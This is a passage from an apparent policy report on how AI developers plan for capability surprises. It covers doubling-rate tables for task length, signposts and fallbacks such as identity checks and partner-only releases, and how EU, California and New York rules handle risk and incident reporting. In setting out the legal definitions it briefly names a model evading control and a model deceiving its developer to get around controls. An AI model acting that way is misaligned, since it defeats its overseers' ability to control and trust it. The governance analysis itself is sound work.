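Beyond 320 hours, nobody outside the company gets the model. The tipping points are levels of ability, so they stay the same whatever the forecast. Only the dates move. Going from 5 hours to 20 takes two doublings:

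| Time for task length to double | Filters stop being enough | Latest start on identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Month 16 | Month 10 |
| 4.7 months | Month 9 | Month 3 |
| 2.35 months | Month 5 | Over a month ago |

The first two rates are AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026, and the last is twice the February pace. The company doesn't know which rate is right, so it starts on the identity checks now rather than waiting until month 10, as the slowest rate would allow. Its signpost is the result of the intrusion test it runs before each release. Senior staff agree in advance that if a new model reaches 20 hours before the checks are ready, the fallback is to offer it only to partners until they are.

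Suppose ability then jumps in month 3 by as much as it would normally grow in seven months at the 4.7-month rate. The new model can complete intrusions of about 22 hours, up from about 8 for its predecessor. The company limits the model to partners from month 3 until the identity checks are ready in month 6. Although the company did not predict the jump, it doesn't need an emergency meeting to decide what to do.

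The developer can also set signposts and fallbacks for its other assumptions. If the plan assumes that models stay about as capable as they were when tested, a signpost might be a customer's scaffold that beats the developer's own by ten percentage points. The fallback would be to limit how long the model can run at a time, until someone has retested it. If the plan assumes that its list of dangers is complete, a signpost might be two incidents in a month that staff can't match to any danger on the list. The fallback would be to stop adding users and begin an open-ended search for missing dangers.

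That last signpost is useful because it doesn't depend on predicting a specific danger. But it is triggered only after two things have gone wrong, and an ability that shows no signs would not trigger it. The method also requires the company to spend money on options it may never use. If progress stops at 15 hours, for example, the identity checks will have been unnecessary. A signpost also doesn't by itself make the company act. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, it was still working out what would follow. Agreeing on a fallback in advance should prevent this, but executives who can ignore the fallback may do so when a competitor has just released a better model.

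### What the law requires after a surprise

Lawmakers have made parts of these methods mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of very large-scale harm) and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and companies can choose to comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

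| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for new risks | Yes, beyond four named risks and partly through open-ended testing | No general duty, but the developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks | Largely follows California |
| Keep a safety margin | Yes, allowing for later gains in ability and for weak elicitation | No | No |
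| Update the plan | Assess the framework yearly, and update a model's report when its justification weakens | Review the framework yearly, and publish major changes with reasons within 30 days | Largely follows California |
| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours |

The European Code deals with surprise most directly. A signatory must say in advance what would undermine its case for releasing a model, and new tools or extra computing at run time can be reasons to reopen that case. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Code and the Californian law, so the framework includes safety margins and conditions for reopening the case for a release. The company reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even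 without direct evidence.

SB 53 mostly requires a developer to publish a framework of its own rules and follow it. Large developers' frameworks must cover topics including how they decide when to update the framework and how they manage risks from internal use. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. But the law doesn't specify where to put a threshold or how wide a margin to leave. It defines catastrophic risk through particular routes: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. Neither the law nor the company's plan would list a dangerous ability outside those routes.

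A legal list can still add a risk to a plan that a company would have left out. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation because the European Code lists it as one of its four risks. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand. Anthropic made no commitments on persuasion in 2025 because it was poorly understood, but under the Code, poor understanding is a reason for more work.

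The reporting duties help other developers and governments learn from a surprise, but they have gaps. The deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of an incident, so the week in which OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack would not have counted towards the deadline. California's definition of a critical safety incident also centres on death, injury and catastrophic harm. A break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside it unless the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

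None of the three sets of rules can make a safeguard exist sooner. If a listed capability arrives early, the European Code requires a signatory not to go ahead while the risk is unacceptable, but the company still needs something to do in the meantime. The planning changes differ in how much they offer at that point:

| Change | Early arrival | Change after testing | Unlisted capability |
|---|---|---|---|
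| Open-ended search and paired indicators | Partial: the required safeguards are known, but someone must build them | Partial: outside indicators may show a new tool or use | Best chance of finding it before harm, with no guarantee |
| Safety cases with conditions for reopening | Weak: they show which argument has failed | Strong, if the developer hears of the change | Weak, unless it upsets an existing claim |
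| Staged access, incident response and held releases | Strong before release, weaker for internal use | Partial for served models, almost none for public weights | Partial: somebody must notice odd behaviour |
| Scheduled and out-of-cycle reviews | Partial: they may come too late | Partial: the wait can last months | Weak, unless reviewers add new rows |
| Planning for assumptions to fail | Strong, if a fallback is ready and leaders use it | Strong for changes that have a signpost | Partial: general signposts react only after incidents |
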